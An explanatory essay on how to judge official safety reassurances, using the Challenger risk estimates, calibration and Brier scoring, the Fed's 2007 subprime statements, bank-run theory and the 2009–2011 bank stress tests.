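# Official reassurance before system failures, and the design of calibrated safety statements

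## What a reassurance claims and how it can be checked

A reassurance is a public statement, by a body with authority or inside knowledge, that a danger is absent, small or under control. Central banks make such statements about loans, ministries about food, regulators about aircraft and, lately, AI companies about their own models. Most listeners cannot inspect the bank or the aircraft themselves, so they can judge only the statement. Waiting to see what happens is a poor test, because even a fairly likely disaster may not happen for years, and until it does, a careless reassurance looks much like a careful one.

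The space shuttle *Challenger* is a useful first case because people inside the programme had estimated the risk of losing a shuttle. NASA, the American space agency, launched *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle had already flown twenty-four times, and every crew had come home. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint between casing sections in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings let hot gas through. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the risk estimates in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. They ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, according to working engineers, to as low as 1 in 100,000, according to managers. Feynman pointed out that at the lowest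 estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

### What twenty-four safe flights could prove

Feynman found that officials at pre-launch reviews often justified taking a risk again by pointing out that an earlier flight had survived it. This raises the question of how strongly a record without failures supports a claim of safety.

If every flight has the same chance *p* of a loss, and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit for *p* at the value that gives a clean record a 5% chance, that is, where $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For *n* above 30, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, hence the name "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting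 series of keyhole operations without a single death. In the published series they checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

For the shuttle, the calculation gives 3/24, or 1 in 8. (The approximation is slightly rough for so few flights; the exact figure is 11.7%.) So twenty-four safe flights ruled out, at 95% confidence, only loss rates worse than about 1 in 8. To support the managers' figure at the same confidence level, NASA would have needed 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one flight a day.

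The record of twenty-four safe flights did little to show whether the managers or the engineers were right. Such a run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was nearly certain if the managers were, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

One in 8 is an upper limit, though, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, and to use all the available information rather than stop at such a limit. For the shuttle, that information included the history of solid-fuel rockets, in which the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early mistakes in new designs and thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, or perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. He then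 doubled the rate because each shuttle carried two boosters.

He did a similar calculation for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so 250,000 seconds is equivalent to 500 missions by a single engine. That gave a chance of 1 in 500 for each engine on each flight, excluding faults that the engineers knew about and had not fixed. Engineers disagreed with one another about these engines, as well as with managers. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000.

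NASA officials replied that the rocket statistics came from unmanned flights. Their safety analysis of February 1985 described the probability of success for a manned vehicle as "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or *ought* to be.

### The parts of a reassurance

A reassurance has five parts: the event being denied, the people it applies to, the period it covers, the degree of likelihood, and the evidence. Speakers often leave one or more of these unstated, and the shuttle programme had trouble with all five.

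A reassurance depends on how it defines the event it rules out. Cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades of a fuel pump in the main engines. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA, under pressure to certify the engines, began counting only blades that had broken right through. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman observed. He allowed that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be harmless. But a listener who heard "no failures" would not have guessed that NASA had changed the definition.

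The people a reassurance covers can shift in the same way. Astronauts who had been test pilots knew roughly what risk they were accepting. Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher on *Challenger*, was aboard partly because NASA presented the shuttle as safe enough for ordinary citizens. People on the ground also had a stake. NASA wrote the 1985 analysis for flights that would carry a plutonium power supply, and an accident on one of them could have spread radioactive material.

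The length of time matters because small chances add up. If each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred flights is 63%. "The risk of flying on the shuttle" could also mean several different figures, depending on which flights the speaker has in mind. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cited the results from the newspaper Florida Today as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by the end. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

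NASA has recently preferred not to say how likely a failure is. Before Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight to the Moon in 2022, the agency put the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 125, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. In March 2026, before four astronauts flew in the same type of capsule on Artemis II, officials declined to give a similar figure. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, would say only that the chance of the mission not going exactly to plan was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. Wall (2026) reports his reasons in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. There was little data, and NASA's models ranked orbital debris and tiny meteors as the greatest danger, whereas the bad events he had in mind had begun during ascent. These are reasonable grounds for not giving a number,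 but officials also said that they had "a good heat shield", and "good" is too vague to check against the outcome.

The figures that did circulate had Feynman's ambiguity. NASA's inspector general had published a figure of 1 in 30 for the loss of a crew on a later Artemis landing mission. Wall reported it as an estimate of the risk, but Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* presents it as a threshold, the most risk the agency will accept. *Artemis II in pictures* (Cutmore, 2026) reports that the Artemis II crew splashed down safely in April. By the exact formula, one safe flight rules out only loss rates above 95%.

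The evidence behind a reassurance can also be checked. After a space shuttle flight in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this a strange use of the term, because the rings were not designed to erode. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

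### Saying in advance what would prove the statement wrong

A statement is falsifiable if the speaker names in advance an observation that would show it to be wrong. A crash could serve as that observation for the "1 in 100,000" estimate, but it would kill seven people. Feynman reasoned that if the risk were that small, one flight after another should be perfect, whereas a much larger risk would produce problems and near failures long before a loss. NASA had already seen several of these. Turning this idea into a working rule for rare dangers takes careful drafting.

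The booster engineers had a prediction of this kind. Their model put the greatest possible erosion of a primary O-ring at 0.090 inches. In June 1985 the booster's maker, Thiokol, took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches. The backup ring was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, told the Presidential Commission that the 0.090 limit held only if the primary ring sealed. He and his colleagues blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the result should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the other booster joints. Mulloy had put a formal constraint on further launches, but he waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

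That August, managers from NASA's Marshall centre and from Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters that it was "safe to continue flying existing design" on certain conditions: a leak check at the higher pressure, clean seals and a proper squeeze on the rings. The statement was decent in form, since an inspector could have checked each condition, but it did not include a minimum temperature. Thiokol had tested how well the rings sprang back to keep contact with the metal. At 100°F a ring kept contact throughout, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol had written to Marshall about these results ten days before the briefing.

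### Calibration and the Brier score

A single flight, whether it crashes or lands safely, is not enough to tell whether 1 in 100 was the right figure. An outsider can learn more by comparing many of a speaker's figures with what happened. A speaker is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. *Faster online calibration without randomization (2022)* gives the usual definition, which goes back to the statistician Dawid. Across all the days on which a forecaster gave a probability of about *p*, the event should have happened on about a fraction *p* of them.

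Suppose a ministry lists twenty unrelated dangers and gives each a 5% chance of occurring within the year. If the ministry is calibrated, about one should occur, though there is a 36% chance that none will and a 38% chance that exactly one will. A year with none is therefore weak evidence that the ministry is calibrated. Four or more would be strong evidence against calibration, since a calibrated ministry would have less than a 2% chance of seeing that many.

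*On Individual Risk (2014)* treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it discredits a forecaster's whole set of forecasts, but a forecaster who passes may still be of little use. The ministry may have given every danger 5% because one danger in twenty occurs in an average year, and in that case nobody learns which one to prepare for. Such forecasts lack what *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers (2023)* calls sharpness, roughly the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

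The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It takes the gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the gap, and averages over all *N* statements:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If one of the twenty dangers occurs, the ministry's score is (0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) ÷ 20 = 0.0475. If it had given every danger a 50% probability, it would have scored 0.25.

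The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing a probability they didn't believe. In its simplest form, the score is the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2.) A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and announces *p* should expect a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Brier also printed the record of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

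Raw scores are hard to compare because some events are easier to predict than others. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* splits the score into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for telling cases apart, and a term for the difficulty of the task, which the forecaster cannot affect. The ministry's score of 0.0475 comes entirely from the difficulty term. A body that deals in rare dangers will therefore get a low score almost whatever it does. If the ministry had declared all twenty dangers impossible, it would have scored 0.05, which is only slightly worse.

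The shuttle figures show the weakness. The table scores three possible statements about each flight: the managers' figure, the engineers' figure, and a round 1 in 10 to represent NASA's later estimate of the early risk. The last column instead gives the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to what happened, averaged in the same way. Lower scores are better there too.

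| Stated chance of loss per flight | Brier score after 24 safe flights | Brier score after *Challenger* | Logarithmic score after *Challenger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0400 | 0.461 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0393 | 0.194 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0420 | 0.193 |

On the eve of the launch, the managers had by far the best Brier score. Even after the loss, they scored better than someone who had said 1 in 10. *The problem with the Brier score* explains that the score depends on differences between probabilities, and 1 in 100,000 differs from 1 in 100 by less than one percentage point. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, and it places the managers far behind. It gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who declares an event impossible if the event then happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules (2021)* concludes that the Brier score may suit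 cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Those cases seldom include official reassurance about disasters.

### Untrue, miscalibrated, dishonest or unlucky

After a disaster people tend to say that the officials "got it wrong", which can mean several different things.

A failure can show that an earlier reassurance was untrue. The loss of a shuttle disproves "No shuttle will be lost this year," but it does not disprove "The chance of a loss this year is 1 in 100," which allows for a loss.

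It can mean that the speaker was badly calibrated. Strictly, showing this takes a series of statements, but a single figure can be so far from the evidence that a long series is unnecessary. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was that far off, given the 121 failed rockets on record. It implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of losing at least one shuttle in twenty-five flights. A *false reassurance* is one that understated the danger on the evidence the speaker had, whether or not harm followed. The managers' figure was a false reassurance on the day before the launch, and it would have remained one if *Challenger* had landed safely.

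Whether a reassurance is dishonest depends on what the speaker believed. Feynman saw two possible explanations for the management figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep its funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean they were almost incredibly out of touch with their own engineers. He did not choose between them, and the number alone is not enough to decide, since a sincere speaker can be wildly miscalibrated and a liar can happen to give the right figure. An investigator would need memos or testimony that show what the managers thought in private.

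The speaker may instead have been reasonable but unlucky. The engineers' figure implied a 22% chance of a loss in the first twenty-five flights, so the accident alone was only weak evidence against it. NASA's later analysis suggests that the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten. Good luck can also make an estimate look more accurate than it is. If the later estimates are right, the chance of completing the first twenty-four flights without a loss was only about 7%.

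### Hindsight and selection

The people who made those later estimates already knew about the accidents, and Hamlin acknowledges that after thirty years it is easy to point to risks that are now obvious. In the recalculation, risk hardly fell over the first twenty-five flights, even as NASA gained experience, and dropped only after accidents had exposed its causes. Pearlman quotes a charitable conclusion, "there was no way to know at the time," from John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011.

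He was half right. Nobody in 1985 could have calculated a 1 in 10 risk of failure with any confidence, but NASA had enough evidence to rule out 1 in 100,000 from the rocket statistics and the eroded seals. An estimate should be judged by what the evidence supported at the time, which may be a range.

A reassurance also has to be judged on its original wording, because later accounts may make it seem more accurate than it was. According to Wall, NASA's inspector general wrote in 2026 that shuttle managers had thought they were running a risk of 1 in 100. When Feynman asked in 1986, that was the engineers' figure, and management's was 1 in 100,000.

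On the night before the launch, the managers and engineers who discussed the cold looked only at flights on which O-rings had suffered what the Presidential Commission called thermal distress (erosion, escaping gas or excessive heating). These flights had launched at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the Commission later included the flights without distress. Three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had shown distress, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven with distress would have been roughly 1 in 300.

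A history of reassurances that were followed by disaster cannot show how often reassurance is wrong. Suppose two agencies each issue a thousand reassurances, and disaster follows ten times at the first and a hundred times at the second. A historian who studies only the ten most famous disasters from each agency will find ten failed reassurances at both, even though the second agency's reassurances failed at ten times the rate. To compare the agencies, the historian also needs the occasions when officials said there was little to fear and were right. The count should also include false alarms, which are warnings of harm that did not come, because an agency could avoid ever giving a false reassurance by warning about everything.

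Cases where a reassurance was not followed by a failure are hard to collect because they leave far fewer records than disasters do. After a disaster, commissions of inquiry take testimony and obtain test reports, so they can often establish what a speaker knew at the time. Hardly anyone investigates this when nothing goes wrong.

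## The Federal Reserve on subprime mortgages, 2007

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a weak credit record. American lenders made slightly more than $600 billion of these loans in 2006 and sold many of them to investors in bundles. Most of the adjustable-rate loans had a low interest rate for two years that then rose. Borrowers had often escaped the higher rate by refinancing, but that became harder once house prices stopped rising. By early 2007, many borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, and several large specialist lenders were bankrupt or up for sale.

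On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank), testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Representative Carolyn Maloney told him that some economists were comparing subprime with the dot-com bubble, and said she hoped he would "provide some reassurance" that they were wrong.

### What Bernanke told Congress

In his prepared statement, *The economic outlook*, Bernanke (2007) judged that the impact of subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". He hedged this judgment with "seems", "likely" and "at this juncture", and promised to keep watching. Later in the statement, he warned that the housing slump could be worse than expected, perhaps because of subprime problems, and could spread further into jobs and consumer spending.

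He acknowledged that late payments had climbed sharply on adjustable-rate subprime mortgages, which made up a little under 10% of all mortgages outstanding, and that early defaults cast "serious doubt" on lenders' standards. His evidence for containment was that prime mortgages (loans to borrowers with good credit) and fixed-rate mortgages of every kind were still performing well.

The evidence was the strongest part of this reassurance. Bernanke gave no date or probability, and he did not define "contained", so a mild recession might have counted as either containment or its failure. But his evidence did imply that trouble among prime borrowers would show he was wrong. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Senator Charles Schumer, who chaired the hearing, told him that friends in New York finance were already seeing defaults creep into the prime market. Bernanke replied that the Fed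 had seen no significant sign of it. His "best guess" was that the effects on the economy would be "relatively small".

The Fed held this view into the summer. In July the Federal Reserve (2007) reported that financial conditions were still generally supportive of growth, despite the deterioration in subprime mortgages. Losses then mounted and, by the Federal Reserve's later account, investors began to doubt even highly rated securities backed by subprime loans.

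Bernanke testified before the same committee again on 8 November (Joint Economic Committee, *The Economic Outlook*, 2008). Schumer reminded him of the March hearing and said that the subprime mess "has not been contained". Bernanke described how the trouble had spread from subprime to securities backed by large prime mortgages, then to company borrowing, until some big banks were less willing to lend to one another. He did not defend his earlier phrase. The part of his March statement about financial markets had proved wrong within months.

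The part about the economy still looked sound. Growth in the third quarter was 3.9%, and Bernanke saw "scant evidence" that the housing slump was dragging down other spending. Schumer asked him to rate the likelihood of a recession from 1 to 10. He declined, saying that the Fed had not calculated a probability and that economists were "extremely bad at predicting turning points". He expected slower but positive growth. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later determined that one had begun in December 2007, the month after he spoke.

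### What Fed officials said in private

The Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Fed officials that sets interest rates, had met a week before the March testimony. The Fed publishes transcripts of these meetings only after about five years, so the members were not speaking to the markets. Their main forecast in the Fed's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 20–21, 2007*, was close to the one Bernanke gave Congress.

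William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, saw few signs that the trouble was spreading to other mortgages or to corporate debt. David Stockton, presenting the staff forecast, assumed little spillover into prime loans and only a small effect on house prices. He expected unemployment to reach 5.1% by the end of 2008, but by then it was above 7%. Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, used the same word as Bernanke when he said the secondary effects of the housing slowdown "seem contained at the moment". Governor Frederic Mishkin thought the media had overplayed subprime.

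Bernanke estimated that subprime defaults put around $50 billion at risk, which he called very small compared with the stock market. A year later, the International Monetary Fund's April 2008 *Global Financial Stability Report* estimated losses on American mortgages and related securities at about $565 billion.

Bernanke did not become much gloomier in private after the markets seized up. According to the transcript of the December 2007 meeting, he told colleagues that he did not expect insolvency or near insolvency at major financial institutions. Officials who were hiding a crisis from the public would have had little reason to reassure one another too.

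In private, officials went further into what might go wrong. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, said that about 40% of first-time buyers in 2005 and 2006 had put no money down. She feared that lenders would pull back sharply, which could conceivably threaten financial stability. Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed described a "dark scenario" in which scarcer credit reduced demand for houses, prices fell further, and spending and growth suffered for a long time. He thought its probability was small but higher than before. Governor Kevin Warsh worried that banks might get stuck with loans and investments they had planned to sell. Summing up, Bernanke said that most members thought extreme outcomes had become more likely, but in public he said only that the uncertainties had "increased somewhat".

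Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked about "alt-A" mortgages, a class between prime and subprime. By his figures, they made up about 20% of 2006 lending for home purchases, and in 81% of them the lender had asked for little or no documentation. Dudley answered that the information on these loans was "not very good" and that people disagreed about which loans counted as alt-A. He saw no evidence of a serious problem but could not rule one out. A week later, Bernanke told Congress that prime and fixed-rate loans were performing well, but he did not mention alt-A loans or the gap in the Fed's knowledge about them.

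Even the reassuring figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The data in Dudley's delinquency chart, in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee March 20-21, 2007 Presentation Materials*, ended in December 2006, but he expected most of the strain from rising interest rates on recent subprime loans to come during the rest of 2007 and 2008. Low default rates on other loans early in a housing slump could not show how those loans would fare later in it, much as twenty-four safe shuttle flights could not show that the twenty-fifth would be safe.

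### Concealment or sincere error

Bernanke had something to gain from playing the problem down, because the Fed shared responsibility for regulating mortgage lending. At the March hearing, Schumer asked why regulators had taken until 2007 to produce underwriting standards. In 2010, Bernanke called the failure to crack down on predatory lending the Fed's "most severe failure" in the crisis (Barr, 2010, *Bernanke rues Fed's subprime failure*).

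The committee also chose its public words with markets in mind. Geithner wanted its March statement to acknowledge the greater risk to growth without leading investors to expect many more interest rate cuts. But that discussion was about signalling future interest rates, and nobody in it proposed hiding what the Fed knew about subprime. The Fed's ability to hide its views was also limited, because it released a summary of the meeting, *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, March 20-21, 2007* (2007), on 11 April, two weeks after the testimony.

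In the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2007), a confidential briefing dated 19 March, staff wrote that it was unclear how subprime would affect the larger housing market. Bernanke told Congress much the same.

This evidence suggests that he believed what he said, but he was wrong. His statement was still a mild form of false reassurance, because he cited the parts of the mortgage market that the Fed could observe and left out a large part with poor data. A fairer statement would have added that this part made up perhaps a fifth of recent home-purchase lending, and that the Fed's chief worry was a small but growing chance of a much worse outcome.

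### How words can stop a run, or start one

In his 2010 testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Bernanke argued that subprime losses triggered the crisis but were too small to explain it on their own. Much of the damage came when investors who had lent for short periods all wanted their money back at once, as in a bank run.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the standard model of a run in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). They later shared a Nobel prize with Bernanke, who won for his work on bank failures in the 1930s. A small example illustrates their idea, with numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic.

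A hundred people each deposit $100, and the bank lends out the whole $10,000. The bank gets back only what it lent if it calls in the loans after one year, but 60% more if it waits two years. It promises $125 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait share whatever is left after two. Everyone knows that 20 people will need their money early.

If only those 20 withdraw, the bank calls in $2,500 of loans to pay them. The remaining $7,500 grows to $12,000, so the 80 who waited get $150 each. Waiting is the better choice, and the bank is sound.

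Now suppose that *w* people withdraw early. Each person who waits gets

$$\frac{1.6 \times (10{,}000 - 125w)}{100 - w}$$

dollars. At *w* = 46 this is still about $126, but at *w* = 47 it drops below $125. So a depositor who expects 47 or more others to withdraw should withdraw too, even with no doubts about the loans. If everyone reasons this way, the bank calls in all its loans, pays the first 80 people in the queue and has nothing for the last 20.

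Both outcomes are stable because people do best by doing what they expect others to do. A central banker whom everyone hears can therefore change the outcome without changing any loans. This also makes forecasts harder to score. "The bank will not fail" may come true because people believed it, and an honest warning that it might fail could cause the failure.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can stop a run by announcing that it will suspend withdrawals after the twentieth customer, as long as it knows how many people really need their money. If it doesn't, deposit insurance works better, because depositors no longer have to guess what others will do. If people trust the insurance, the government may never have to pay. Reassurance alone is weaker, because a depositor who hears an official say that a bank is safe may wonder why the official felt the need to say so.

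There is no case for reassurance if the loans are bad. Suppose they return only the original $10,000 however long the bank waits. After 20 early withdrawals of $125 each, the 80 people who wait share $7,500, or about $94 each. Reassurance cannot raise the total, so it only shifts the loss onto the people who believed it. Before reassuring anyone, an official therefore needs good evidence that the bank would be sound if depositors didn't rush to withdraw. Regulators later tried to provide that evidence with stress tests.

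In March 2007, Dudley told the committee that the deterioration in the subprime market came mostly from fundamentals, and he blamed lax lending and the change in house prices. Calming investors would not have made those borrowers able to pay. The trouble in August was more like a run. Investors pulled back from asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that financed pools of loans, even where those loans were unrelated to mortgages. The Fed supplied extra cash to the markets and cut its rate for direct loans to banks by half a percentage point.

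Bernanke did withhold information after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and his reason fits the model. In his memoir, *The Courage to Act* (2015), he wrote that he and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had agreed to be vague about whether they could have saved Lehman, because they feared that admitting they had lacked the power would put more pressure on other weak firms. By 2010 he regretted being vague, which had encouraged a belief that they had chosen to let Lehman fail. His motive was respectable, but this was much closer to concealment than anything he said about subprime mortgages in March 2007.

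### Evidence from central banks' stability reports

Bernanke's testimony is famous because a crisis followed. Many central banks publish regular financial stability reports whether or not a crisis is coming, so they are a better sample of official statements.

Martin Čihák (2006), in *How Do Central Banks Write on Financial Stability?*, found that nearly all central banks' financial stability reports opened with a favourable verdict on the home country's financial system. Readers can therefore learn very little from a favourable opening.

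Markets react to the tone of central bank statements about financial stability. In *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (2014), Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher used software to score the optimism of more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over fourteen years, then looked at what share prices did afterwards. Stability reports tended to move prices in the direction of their tone, and markets became less volatile after them. Speeches and interviews had little effect in quiet times but a substantial one during the crisis of 2007 to 2010. This stronger effect during the crisis fits the Diamond–Dybvig account, in which a public statement matters most when people are unsure what everyone else will do. The results don't show whether investors were right to rely on the statements.

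In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (2021), Ricardo Correa and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. They measured the balance of negative over positive words in reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2017, using a dictionary they built because ordinary word lists misclassify words in financial prose. The tone mostly followed conditions in the banking sector, and it tended to become more negative before banking crises. So the reports contained some warning, at least for readers who compared each one with the last. However, the result depends heavily on one episode, since most of the banking crises in those years were part of the same global financial crisis. Tone is also much harder to score for accuracy than a stated probability.

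*Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (Londono, Claessens and Correa, 2021) applied the same kind of measure to 24 central banks. When conditions worsened, the banks that sat on committees with other regulators wrote more calmly than the rest, yet their reports did more to prevent further deterioration. One plausible reason is that these banks could also act on the danger.

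## Bank stress tests in the United States and Europe, 2009 to 2011

According to a summary by the New York Fed (2011), investors in early 2009 did not know what American banks' assets were worth, which banks held the worst of them, or how the government would treat a bank that ran short of capital. That February the Treasury announced that supervisors would test whether the 19 largest banks could get through a recession worse than forecasters expected. In May the supervisors published each bank's results, although they normally keep such findings confidential. European supervisors published similar tests in July 2010 and July 2011. After each European test, banks that had passed needed a rescue within months.

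### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a bad recession. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, so losses use it up before they reach depositors.

Supervisors first write an adverse scenario, with figures for growth, unemployment and house prices. Each bank then projects its losses and income over the next two years. Banks have reason to be optimistic, so in the American test more than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists checked the projections against their own estimates, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Finally, the supervisors subtract the losses and compare the remaining capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, with a pass mark. Riskier loans and investments count for more in risk-weighted assets.

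For example, Regions Financial, a bank based in Alabama, started with $7.6 billion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first. The Federal Reserve projected $9.2 billion of losses and $3.3 billion of earnings (after additions to reserves), which would leave $1.7 billion of common equity. The pass mark was 4% of risk-weighted assets, or about $4.7 billion, so Regions was about $3 billion short. The official shortfall, which also allowed for tax, dividends and some accounting changes, was $2.9 billion.

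The three tests differed most in the size of the shortfall they found.

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Europe, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Adverse scenario | GDP falls 3.3% in 2009, grows 0.5% in 2010 | EU GDP flat in 2010, falls 0.4% in 2011 | GDP 4 percentage points below the baseline forecast |
| Pass mark | 4% common equity and 6% Tier 1 (a broader measure of capital) | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 (mostly common equity) |
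| Projected losses over two years | $599 billion | €566 billion | about €400 billion in provisions |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

### What happened to the banks

The American shortfall was $185 billion based on the banks' accounts at the end of 2008. It fell to $75 billion once supervisors counted early 2009 earnings and deals the banks had already made. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the reduction, partly by swapping preferred shares for common ones. The swap gave it more of the capital that absorbs losses first, but no new cash. Bank of America had the largest remaining shortfall, at $33.9 billion. By November 2009, nine of the ten banks had covered their shortfalls without new government money. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, needed more money from the Treasury.

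In Europe, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the 2010 test, but national supervisors ran it and decided what to do about banks that failed. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) found "rather strong resilience" in the banking system as a whole. It also warned against complacency and noted that the result depended partly on government support.

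Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the 2010 test. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks. The following March the Irish central bank told four banks to raise another €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall the test had found across Europe. The Irish banks failed even though the EU economy grew by about 2% in 2010, whereas the test's adverse scenario had assumed no growth. Their loan losses were worse than the test had projected, and its shock to government bonds was probably too mild as well.

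The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, used a stricter definition of capital and challenged the banks' figures through three rounds of submissions. One German bank, Helaba, withdrew shortly before publication in a dispute over what counted as capital. The EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gave results both with and without the capital that banks had raised between January and April. Without that capital, 20 banks fell short by a total of €26.8 billion, and the three Irish banks ended the scenario with average core capital of −0.1%. Counting it raised the Irish average to 9.8% and reduced the number of failing banks in Europe to eight. *8 banks fail Europe’s stress test* (Barr, 2011) reported that five were Spanish, two Greek and one Austrian.

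Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European Banking Authority's (EBA) July 2011 stress test with a capital ratio above 10%, twice the pass mark. Less than three months later, in October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break it up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had used short-term loans to pay for long-term investments, and lenders had stopped renewing the loans. The EBA's scenario included higher borrowing costs but assumed that banks would keep the same mix of funding, so a bank could pass with plenty of capital and still run out of cash.

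### Why investors believed the American test more

The best evidence that investors learned from the American test comes from event studies, which measure how a company's shares move around an announcement after subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The larger a bank's shortfall was relative to what investors expected, the worse its returns. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that the Fed's stress tests also produced information about the industry as a whole. Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro (2015) found that American tests were most informative in times of financial distress.

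Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) suggested in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, an earlier version of their study, that the test had helped to end the panic. This is plausible, but comparing one bank's shares with another's cannot show whether confidence rose in all banks.

The evidence that people doubted the European tests is rougher. The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010) reported that many critics thought the 2010 test too easy. In *Eight Banks Fail European Stress Tests*, the finance blog Calculated Risk (2011) doubted that €2.5 billion could be enough on the day the results came out.

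All three tests published results for each bank, so publication does not explain the difference. The European tests also published each bank's holdings of government debt. Andrea Enria, who chaired the EBA, promised "unprecedented transparency" (Enria (2011), in *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results*), and the EBA kept that promise.

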